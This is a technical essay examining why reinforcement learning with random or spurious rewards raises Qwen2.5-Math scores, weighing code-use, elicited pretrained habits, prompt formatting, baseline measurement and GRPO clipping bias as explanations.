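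The fixed-accuracy estimate, by contrast, may attribute too little of the gain to the switch to code. It assumes that code works only as well on the problems where the model switched as it does on average, but the model solved 69.0 per cent of those problems, and they may suit code particularly well. Deciding between the two estimates requires an experiment that changes code use directly.

### Making the model use Python

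Shao and colleagues first increased code-style reasoning without any training, by forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 36.2 to 60.4 per cent.

The 7B result is higher than the 60.9 per cent accuracy of the code answers that the model gave unprompted. If its accuracy on those 325 problems stayed the same, it must have solved about 71 per cent of the other 175, compared with 28.0 per cent before. After random-reward training, the model solved a similar share, 69.0 per cent, of the problems that moved from language to code. This similarity suggests that the model could have produced most of those 64 extra answers before training if it had used Python. It is the strongest evidence among the findings for the code explanation.

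But the opening sentence may do more than add code. Qwen2.5-7B already used Python in 92.2 per cent of its answers. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising that share to 100 per cent should have lowered its score by less than two points, yet the score fell from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent. The forced opening must have made its code answers worse, and it might have improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers in some way other than by adding code. The paragraph of Lorem ipsum raised that model's score to 68.8 per cent, more than the Python sentence did. The comparison of prompts that included it covers accuracy and formatting but not code use, so the Lorem ipsum may also prompt the model to write Python.

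The prompt's effect on the remaining models mostly fits the hypothesis. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct lost 28.6 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6, as expected of models with no useful habit of writing code. The two OLMo models lost one to three points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote code unprompted, is an exception because it improved from 3.0 to 13.0 per cent.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the string "python" and 0 for any other, regardless of whether the answer was correct. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models made large gains, at least matching those from the Python prompt, while other models gained little. It is less clear what caused the gains, because 20 steps of reinforcement learning can change more than whether a model uses code. For example,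 a model that learns to write a complete program might also stop rambling.

### Withholding reward from answers with code

If more code causes the gain, preventing the increase should remove it. Shao and colleagues tested this with compound rewards. An answer earned 1 only if it satisfied the original reward and did not contain "python". They ran these experiments for about 60 steps with three of the original rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded differently to each:

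- With the format reward, the model no longer improved, as the hypothesis predicts.
- With incorrect labels, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as it had been without the restriction. On AMC and AIME there was still a gain, but a smaller one.
- With correct answers, the model still improved.

The incorrect-label result is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the code explanation. In the unrestricted run, problems on which the model switched from language to code contributed 59 per cent of the gain by step 150. If those problems had needed code, penalising it should have removed much of the model's improvement on MATH-500. Apparently the model improved in other ways that worked about as well on that benchmark, though not on the harder ones. The earlier contribution scores are therefore a poor guide to how the model would have performed without code.

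Shao and colleagues don't claim that code reasoning explains the whole effect. They accept that other useful behaviours, such as less repetition, may have taken its place. This makes their position easier to defend but harder to test, because a proponent can attribute any gain that survives without code to some other behaviour from pretraining. Proponents have to name those behaviours before an experiment can count against the broader hypothesis.

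None of the compound rewards included the coin flip, the most important case here. A coin flip combined with a no-code requirement would no longer be a random reward. It would favour answers without code, which would earn 1 half of the time, while answers with code would always earn 0. A cleaner experiment would keep the coin-flip reward and prevent the model from generating the word "python" in both training and testing. If the score still rose by about 20 points, code could not be necessary for the random-reward gain.

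Discouraging code often helped the models that do worse with it. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when Shao and colleagues trained it with the format or incorrect-label reward alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when they added a restriction on Python. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the restriction than without it. These results make sense if weak rewards help mainly by moving a model towards whichever strategy suits it, which for these two models is reasoning in words.

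### Gains without useful code

Qwen2.5-7B is another check, because using more code should lower its score. Under correct, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards, it used code less and its accuracy rose. Averaged over the rewards that changed its strategy, problems on which it switched from code to language accounted for 93.9 per cent of a 30.6-point gain. The change of strategy again can't explain the whole gain, because the model reached about 72 per cent, well above the 61.5 per cent it scored before training when it answered in language.

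Shao and colleagues found that some rewards reduce this model's code use, but random rewards were not among them. Yet *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from 40.8 to 57.5 per cent. The training used the same DeepScaleR problems and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. If accuracy on code and word answers stayed at the levels Shao and colleagues measured, writing code even more often would have left the score at about 40 per cent. To reach 57.5 per cent by changing strategy alone, the model would have had to cut its code use from 92 to about 19 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different training settings and only 39 of the untrained model's answers were in words. Still, the 16.7-point gain is difficult to explain by more code use, and explaining it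 by less would require random rewards to suppress the model's most common behaviour.

Mao and colleagues' experiments on OLMo 2 checkpoints are a less direct comparison. They trained one checkpoint from early in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more carefully chosen data. Random rewards raised its accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems by an average of 26.8 points, though the improvement came mainly from four of the eight runs. The finished OLMo2-7B base model wrote no Python on MATH-500. Those problems are different, but code reasoning is still unlikely to explain the earlier checkpoint's gain.

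## Which other pretrained behaviours can weak rewards bring out?

Code reasoning accounts for only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement, so if training brought out existing skills, it must have brought out others too. The elicitation hypothesis is that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses skills it already has from pretraining, and need not create new ones. Shao and colleagues apply it only to RLVR at the compute scales of open-source projects. In a post on Interconnects, Lambert accepts it for small academic experiments but expects much larger training runs to teach models new behaviours. He quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who points out that reinforcement learning taught programs to play Go and chess better than humans, given a clean enough reward signal. A coin-flip reward carries no information about mathematics, so any ability that appears after random-reward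 training must have another source, and the pretrained weights are the obvious candidate.

### What would count against elicitation

Suppose a model uses strategy $b$ for a share $p_b$ of its answers, and those answers are right with probability $a_b$. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_b p_b\, a_b$$

In its strictest form, the hypothesis is that training changes only the shares $p_b$, not the accuracies $a_b$. This fails for Qwen2.5-Math-7B if code and words are the only two strategies counted, because the model's answers in words became much more accurate. But "answers in words" may be too coarse a category, since training could have moved the model from rambling answers to tidy ones. With fine enough categories, any improvement can be described as a change in shares. A test therefore needs a named behaviour that researchers can measure separately from correctness.

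It would count against the hypothesis if a trained model solved problems that the original never solves in a very large number of attempts, if models that lack the named behaviour gained just as much, or if the behaviour became more common without affecting accuracy. The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new abilities. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that base models given 1,024 attempts per question already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The hypothesis also leaves open whether training brings out a skill or a memorised answer, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that it brings out a memorised answer.

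### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Researchers have given most attention to self-reflection, in which a model checks or revises its own work partway through an answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and reported that reflection emerged during training. If the base model already reflected, training may only have made it do so more often.

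Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on six base models: three from the Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. They asked each model 500 questions from the MATH training set and sampled eight answers per question at various temperatures. They counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" or "think again" and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged it reflective. Each method made mistakes when used alone. For example, the phrase search flagged an answer that said to increase a number and "check again" as a step in a search procedure.

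Nearly all the base models reflected, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one answer: "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." However, Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing reflection if any of its eight answers did. A model that reflected in 2 per cent of its answers, regardless of the question, would therefore be counted as reflecting on about 15 per cent of questions. The result shows that models reflected before reinforcement learning, but not that they did so often.

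Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, looked for reflection even earlier. They took 40 checkpoints, copies of OLMo 2 models saved at different points in pretraining, and gave them problems with reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The text ended with the word "Wait," and the model had to continue from there. The faulty reasoning came from another source in one version of the test and from the OLMo models' own failed attempts in the other.

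Shah and colleagues tested 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set, using six task sets. They found at least one case of reflection in 231 combinations when the errors came from elsewhere, and in 154 when the models had made the errors themselves. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

These numbers need careful interpretation. One success is a low bar when the largest task set has 9,070 problems, and the word "Wait," prompts the model to reconsider. Shah and colleagues also count every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error, reasoning that it must have overcome the faulty logic. Reflection under this broad definition therefore can't independently predict correctness. They use a separate classifier to find answers that openly acknowledge the mistake, and these became more common as pretraining went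 on.

The OLMo results also complicate any simple link between reflection and gains from random rewards. Shah and colleagues found self-correction in OLMo-2-7B on all six sets of tasks after four trillion tokens of pretraining, yet Shao and colleagues' OLMo2-7B stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B may reflect too rarely without a cue, or reflection may not be what improves Qwen's answers.

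### Adding the behaviour to a model that lacks it

The best causal evidence comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), in which Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received rewards for correct solutions. After 250 steps of PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives, Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

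Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in Qwen's and Llama's answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen used all four considerably more than Llama did. To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained the behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama improved as much as Qwen.

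Example solutions with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they contained the same behaviours. Solutions padded to the same length with meaningless tokens did not help, and Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone was not the cause of the improvement. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four behaviours also brought Llama level with Qwen, while similar text with few of them had little effect.

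This is good evidence that a model's existing habits affect how much it learns from correct rewards, but weaker evidence about random ones. Gandhi and colleagues reason that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful answers, and random rewards do not distinguish successful answers from failures. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, their training also favoured the more useful ones, increasing checking and backtracking but reducing subgoals and working backwards. Random rewards offer no obvious way to make that selection.

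### Do reflective answers do better?

Gandhi and colleagues link the behaviours to how much a model improves during training. Liu and colleagues instead examined whether reflective answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero are more likely to be right. They chose questions to which the model had given at least one reflective answer in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

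Comparing answers to the same question removes one source of bias, since harder questions may provoke more reflection. But a model may also be more likely to reconsider after it has made a mistake. Reflective answers would then start at a disadvantage, and reflection could be helping even if those answers are only as accurate as the others.

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports a more favourable result from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. The examples contained one to six reflections, and the training sets had equal numbers of tokens. Models trained on more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer answers. But imitating longer solutions could improve a model in several ways, so this doesn't show that reflecting on a particular problem made the answer right.

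Counting reflective phrases can also miss what a model is doing. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the solution, still checking its work but without saying so. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracks much the same behaviours with GPT-4o as the judge, but replaces working backwards with listing possible cases because working backwards did not suit its tasks. The behaviours a study can find therefore depend partly on which ones it looks for.

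### Which habits training selects

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen was pretrained on, so it is hard to trace a behaviour to its source. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on public data. The data included three collections of solved mathematics problems with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in words. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to grade-school problems, the models wrote almost entirely in one format. A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three collections, switched to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the training problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch.

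The format that took over was not always the most common one. In one experiment, 62 per cent of a model's answers before reinforcement learning used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent used TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's took over. It was usually the more accurate format for models of this size. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, its format took over instead, even though TinyGSM's was still more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. Models with a billion parameters tended to end up writing solutions in words.

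Rewarding correct answers can make a rare format common if that format succeeds more often, but random rewards give no format this advantage. If Shao and colleagues are right that training on random rewards amplifies what a model already tends to do, the same small models should usually settle on their most common format under random rewards, whether or not it is the most accurate. This would be easy to test because the experimenter knows the pretraining data and can identify each format automatically.

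Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, so it had no other solution format to switch to. Reinforcement learning still improved its accuracy, and its programs became more uniform in details such as quotation marks. Training can therefore improve answers within a format as well as change which format a model uses. Qwen's answers in words improved in a similar way.

Among the studies of pretrained behaviours discussed here, only Shao and colleagues' used random rewards. Gandhi, Liu and Zhao and their colleagues rewarded correct answers, Shah and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and *First Try Matters* used imitation.

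### Less repetition

Shao and colleagues also rewarded a simpler behaviour, avoiding repetition. An answer received a reward of 0 if any string occurred more than ten times in it, and 1 otherwise. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models do, and a model stuck in a loop may never reach a final answer. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC. Other models gained little or got worse, as one would expect if they had less repetition to remove.

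Like the format reward, the repetition penalty pushes the model in a consistent direction, so the experiment doesn't show that random rewards reduce repetition. Showing that would require counting repeated strings during a random-reward run. Penalising repetition also favours answers with code, so some of the gain could come from more code rather than less repetition.

### Answers the grader can read

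An answer can also fail because the grading program can't find it. Shao and colleagues measured how often this happened with five prompts: the default for Qwen2.5-Math, one from Zeng and colleagues, one from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), the words "Math Problem:", and a passage of Lorem ipsum. The last column below divides each score by the share of answers the program could find, assuming it marked all the others wrong.

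| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Readable answers (%) | MATH-500 score (%) | Accuracy of readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 78.9 | 49.4 | 62.6 |
| "Math Problem:" | 72.1 | 55.8 | 77.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 93.1 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 85.4 | 63.2 | 74.0 |
| Lorem ipsum | 84.1 | 68.8 | 81.8 |

With the default prompt, about a fifth of the answers were unreadable. If training made them all readable and they were as accurate as the rest, the change in formatting alone would raise the score by 13.2 points to 62.6 per cent. The format reward produced a similar gain of 13.8 points over 300 steps, but the match may be a coincidence, since the same run scored 71.4 per cent halfway through.

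Training on random rewards raised the model's score to 70.8 per cent. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because making every unreadable answer readable would have raised the score only to 70.5 per cent, even if all those answers had contained correct solutions. Differences between prompts also suggest that formatting is not the only factor. "Math Problem:" produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt but a higher score, and the prompt with the most readable answers had only the third-highest score.

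### Why would placeholder text help?

Shao and colleagues generated the Lorem ipsum text with a LaTeX tool. They put one sentence in the system prompt and a longer passage before each question. On their blog, they asked whether the resulting gain of 19.4 points was "a feature or a bug".

Better formatting explains little of the improvement. The share of readable answers rose by 5.2 points, which would have raised overall accuracy by about 3.3 points if the accuracy of readable answers had stayed at 62.6 per cent. The rest of the improvement came from readable answers being right more often.

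The new prompt may matter more for what it removed than for what it added. Zeng and colleagues' prompt contains the same instructions as Qwen's default but puts them after the question and uses "You are a helpful Assistant." as the system prompt. This rearrangement raised the score by 13.8 points.

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the question, without instructions or the markers that normally separate the parts of a conversation. It scored 69.0 per cent on MATH-500, almost the same as the Lorem ipsum score, compared with 50.6 per cent with Qwen's template. With the template that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, it got nothing right. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions followed directly by their answers, so a question alone looks more like its training data than a question with instructions does.

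The Lorem ipsum prompt also ends with the question and gives no instructions, so the same explanation may apply. It can't be complete, though, because some placeholder passages also removed the default instructions and did not work.

### Measuring gains from a better starting point

*Spurious Rewards* is one of several reinforcement learning papers that started from a low score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers, including this one, with Qwen's official figures and standardised evaluations, and concluded that most had understated the original model's ability. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when evaluated properly. The likely causes include poor prompts, unreliable answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures and tight limits on answer length, all of which an experimenter can fix without training.

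Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 per cent on MATH-500. Against that baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 to 6.5 points, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. But this comparison is unfair because the original model was tested under better conditions than the trained models. Testing the trained models under the same conditions might raise their scores too, perhaps by as much.

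*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes two more problems. Some reports evaluate the trained and original models with different budgets, and training can make a model answer confidently where it used to abstain. A model that attempts more questions will get some of the extra ones right even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct rewards with three different template settings. Before training, its average score over five benchmarks was 7.9 per cent with DeepSeek's template, 24.2 with Qwen's and 33.1 with none. After training on a suitable set of problems, it scored about 40 per cent in every case, so training appeared to add about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. They conclude that a template that doesn't suit the model destroys ability, which reinforcement learning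 then rebuilds.

Shao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 7B model, using random rewards among others, and evaluated each model with the prompt it was trained on. Models trained with the default prompt, "Math Problem:" and Zeng and colleagues' prompt ended up with similar scores, although their starting scores differed by as much as 13.8 points. They conjecture that training can easily bring out most of what a prompt can.

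The main random-reward run fits that description, since the trained model scored barely higher than the original model did with the Lorem ipsum prompt. The model trained on correct rewards scored 9.7 points above that Lorem ipsum result, and higher than the original model did with any of the five prompts.

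## How could clipping give random rewards a direction?

Without clipping, random rewards produce an average update of zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping gives the updates a direction. It removes some gradients, and under random rewards the remaining ones no longer cancel. This would explain what changes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while better habits and better formatting may explain why the changed model scores higher.

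### Averaging over the coin flips

A token with importance ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$ contributes $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ to the gradient, leaving out a factor for the rollout's length that doesn't affect the sign. Clipping sets this contribution to zero if $A$ is positive and $\rho$ is above $1+\varepsilon$, or if $A$ is negative and $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$.

The next step averages over the coin flips while holding the ratio fixed, which is valid as long as the reward is independent of the ratio. Let $\mu$ be the average contribution of the positive advantages:

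$$\mu = P(A>0)\;\mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0]$$

Since the expected advantage is zero, the negative advantages must contribute exactly $-\mu$. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average size of an advantage is 0.967 for a fair coin and 16 rollouts, and $\mu$ is half of that, about 0.48. What remains after clipping depends on where the ratio lies:

| Ratio $\rho$ | From positive advantages | From negative advantages | Average push |
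|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $+\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ | 0 (clipped) | $+\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ |
| Within the limits | $+\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ | 0 |
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 (clipped) | $-\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ |

The clipping bias is the average of the table's last column over all tokens in the batch. One intermediate line in Shao and colleagues' appendix has a reversed inequality sign, but their final result agrees with the table.

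The denominator of the ratio is fixed during a batch, so raising the ratio means raising the token's probability. If earlier updates have made a token much less likely than it was in the frozen copy, only positive advantages still affect it, so the average push is upwards. If they have made it much more likely, only negative advantages still affect it, so the average push is downwards. A token gets this average push back towards the clipping range only after an update has taken it outside. In their slides, Shao and colleagues describe this more loosely as a bias that "discourages the model from leaving the clipping region".

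This result doesn't depend on correctness or on the token's original probability, so we can't tell from the table alone whether clipping favours what the model already tends to write.

### Why likely tokens might benefit

Shao and colleagues answer that question with an example that uses their clipping limit of 0.2. A token that had probability 0.85 in the frozen copy has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches that limit or gets the downward push. A token that had probability 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and a small change can take it past either. They conclude that unlikely tokens get the downward push more often, which concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely.

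The rare token's range is only 0.008 wide, but that exaggerates how easily training can leave it. A gradient step doesn't change probabilities directly. It changes scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities. For a choice between two options, the difference between their scores is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and in those units the limits are as follows:

| Original probability | Shift needed to reach upper limit | Shift needed to reach lower limit |
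|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.19 | −0.23 |
| 0.85 | cannot reach it | −0.98 |

Suppose the updates in a batch shift the log-odds at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rare token would be above its range about 3 per cent of the time and below it about 1 per cent, so downward pushes would outnumber upward ones. The likely token would almost never leave its range, since leaving would take a shift of nearly ten standard deviations.

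This suggests that a likely token gains mainly because clipping holds back the alternatives, and rarely because of a push on the token itself. To find the net effect, we have to count the pushes on both options. Suppose the likely option starts with a probability of 0.85 and the only alternative with 0.15. The alternative's limits are 0.12, which it reaches when the likely option is at 0.88, and 0.18, which it reaches when the likely option is at 0.82.

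| Likely option's current probability | Shift in its log-odds | Average push on the likely option |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.88 | above +0.26 | down, because the alternative has fallen below its lower limit |
| 0.82 to 0.88 | −0.22 to +0.26 | none |
| 0.68 to 0.82 | −0.98 to −0.22 | up, because the alternative has risen above its upper limit |
| Below 0.68 | below −0.98 | up from both options, so twice as strong |

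The rival's lower limit therefore does push the likely option down, an effect missing from the example with 1.02. But the upward push is stronger. Each push on the log-odds has size $\mu\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the likely option's current probability. This is $0.148\mu$ for the upward push at $q = 0.82$ and $0.106\mu$ for the downward push at $q = 0.88$. The upward push also begins after a slightly smaller shift in the log-odds, and it doubles when $q$ falls below 0.68. If random updates shift the log-odds up and down equally often, clipping will on average favour the option that was already more likely. If the two options start out equally likely, the pushes balance and clipping has no net effect.

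The effect can build up across batches because GRPO makes a new frozen copy of the model for each batch, which resets the clipping limits around the current probabilities. If the likely option rises from 0.85 to 0.87 during one batch, the next batch uses 0.87 as its reference, and nothing pulls the option back to 0.85. In each batch, clipping reverses slightly more of the downward moves than of the upward ones, and this difference could add up over 300 batches.

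### Clip-Higher

Shao and colleagues credit the idea behind their example to *DAPO* (2025), which describes a similar problem in training with correct rewards. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University were training Qwen2.5-32B with up to 16 gradient updates per batch, and the model's answers to some prompts had become nearly identical. *DAPO* points out that at the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops rewarding the increase, while a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. In these runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

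Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128. They kept the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. When they added Clip-Higher to a partly improved version of GRPO, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38.

Clipping causes different problems with correct and random rewards. When rewards are correct, the upper limit can stop an unlikely token from becoming as common as it should. Random rewards give no reason to make any token more common, but the upper limit still matters because it removes the positive advantages that would otherwise cancel the negative ones.

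Later work shows that clipping allows rare tokens smaller absolute changes in probability than common ones. *BandPO* (2026) shows that the permitted change is proportional to the token's original probability, so a very rare token has almost no room to increase. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability has changed by only about one percentage point. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, which is still within the range, although its probability has changed by 19 percentage points.

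The ratios of rare tokens also vary more. When a token's score changes by a small amount $\Delta$, its ratio changes by roughly $(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is its original probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) therefore predicts that the variance of the ratio is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, and a fit to training data gave an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14. By this formula, the ratio of a token with probability 0.02 varies about 6.5 times as widely as that of a token with probability 0.85. Both tokens have the same clipping limits, so clipping affects the rare one far more often.

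A net push towards the likely option also requires choices to be lopsided, as most are in trained language models. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of the positions in the model's answers. They also reset a model's weights so that it gave every token a similar probability, then trained it on random rewards. Its entropy stayed roughly constant, as expected if clipping has no net effect on evenly balanced choices.

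### A bandit with two equal arms

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues looked for the bias in a bandit problem, a much simpler setting than a language model. Here, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Their learner had two arms with the same average reward, so it had no reason to change how often it chose each. As theory predicts, training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not favour either arm. GRPO shifted the learner towards whichever arm it had been more likely to choose at the start.

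The calculation for two options predicts a drift in this direction. The bandit also avoids many complications of language models, because it has no pretraining, benchmark or grader, and each answer is a single choice.

However, GRPO also differs from REINFORCE in dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which Oertell and colleagues list alongside clipping as a possible source of bias. This division can't create a preference between arms with identical reward distributions, because the rewards in a group remain interchangeable. It could create one if the arms have the same average reward but one varies more than the other. The best check would be to run GRPO on the same bandit without clipping.

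*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also models GRPO as a bandit, with recurring ways of reasoning as the arms, but it concludes that training favors neither right nor wrong reasoning when the checker can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In its model, the share of wrong reasoning changes at a rate that depends only on how well the checker separates them. The two results are compatible if clipping causes the drift, because the rate in this model does not depend on clipping.

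### How many updates per batch?

Clipping can't act on the first update of a batch, so the clipping bias is exactly zero when there is only one update per batch. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so clipping could act on seven of them, or about 2,100 of the 2,400 updates in a full run. It should be most active towards the end of a batch, when the model has had the most time to move away from the frozen copy.

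In practice, however, some ratios will be outside the range before any update if a system takes the old probabilities from the program that generates rollouts and the new ones from a different program that computes gradients. Training systems often use separate programs for these two tasks, and Qi and colleagues found that the programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The difference is greatest for unlikely tokens. A system that computes both the old and new probabilities with the same program avoids this problem.

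In a controlled test, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one update, copied the model and its optimiser state, and then made the second update in four ways: with no clipping, with only the lower limit, with only the upper limit, and with both. Everything else was the same. The upper limit reduced entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. With both limits on, entropy was about 0.0009 lower than with neither.

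These signs match the two-option example, where the upper limit on the unlikely option favours the likely option and the lower limit restrains it. The test adds evidence from a real language model and a standard optimiser, whereas the derivation deals with average gradients. But the test used correct rewards and a single update, so it can't show how much the effect builds up over many updates with random rewards.

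The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is difficult to reconcile with the clipping explanation. In that run, $\mu$ is only about 0.004, less than a hundredth of its value with a fair coin. Only about 27 per cent of batches have a reward in two or more of their 64 groups. In the rest, at most one group has a gradient. If that group's rollouts all belong to the same update, no other rollout in the batch has changed the weights before that update, and the group's ratios should still be 1.

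Clipping would then have almost nothing to act on, yet accuracy rose by about as much as in the other runs. The optimiser may partly explain this. AdamW, which most such training uses, rescales gradients according to their recent size, so tiny gradients can still produce sizeable steps. Its momentum also keeps the weights moving in recent directions even when the current gradient is zero, which could carry some ratios out of range. Shao and colleagues' derivation includes neither effect. Measuring how often clipping acted in this run would show whether the run is a serious problem for their explanation.

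### When training reuses rollouts

Like the proof for the unclipped case, the derivation assumes that a rollout's reward has not already influenced its ratio. This assumption fails slightly if the software splits a group between updates. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so those used in earlier updates carry information about those used later.

It fails more seriously when training makes several passes over the same rollouts. If a rollout has a positive advantage, the first pass raises the probability of its tokens, and some may exceed the upper limit. On the second pass, the tokens above that limit will tend to have positive advantages, and clipping removes their gradients. Few tokens with negative advantages will be above the limit to produce the downward push. Clipping then mostly stops changes already under way and seldom reverses them.

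*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* offers a theory that fits this case better. It assumes that tokens with higher advantages tend to have higher ratios, as they would after an earlier pass over the same rollouts. With few updates per batch, unlikely tokens contribute most to the gradient because their scores respond most strongly. With many updates, their ratios spread so widely that clipping removes much of their contribution, and likely tokens contribute most instead. Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics with GRPO, showed the same reversal.

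The experiments compared 2 updates per batch with 16, and Shao and colleagues used 8, which is between the two. The clipped gradient also pointed about 47 degrees away from the gradient computed in a single step, although the two were similar in size. Clipping can therefore change the direction of training considerably. But the angle includes the effect of the weights moving between updates, so clipping may not account for all of it.

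The same paper proposes wider limits for groups of tokens whose ratios vary more. With these limits and 16 updates per batch, Qwen2.5-7B reached 80.5 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76.7 per cent with *DAPO*'s fixed limits. This is further evidence that uneven clipping matters in practice, though the rewards again carried information.

### From tokens to strategies

Even if clipping favours likely tokens, it does not necessarily favour code, because a model's most common strategy may not begin with its most likely first token. Suppose a model uses code in 60 per cent of its answers and only words in the rest. It begins the code answers with one of four tokens, each with probability 0.15, and all the others with the same token, with probability 0.40. Clipping would tend to favour that token over each of the four code openings, and so make code rarer even though it is the more common strategy.

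The bias also depends on context. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65 per cent of its answers overall, but presumably much more often on some problems than on others. After 150 steps of random rewards, it used code on 142 of the 175 problems that it had first answered in words. This would be unexpected if clipping simply strengthened the model's existing preference on each problem, because code should then have become more common where the model preferred code and less common where it preferred words.

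Since the same weights produce every answer, an update that makes code more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. Code is already the more likely approach on most problems, so the updates towards it might outweigh the updates away from it. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about how the network generalises that the derivation doesn't establish. A direct test would measure the probability of starting a program on each problem during training, including problems where it was initially low.

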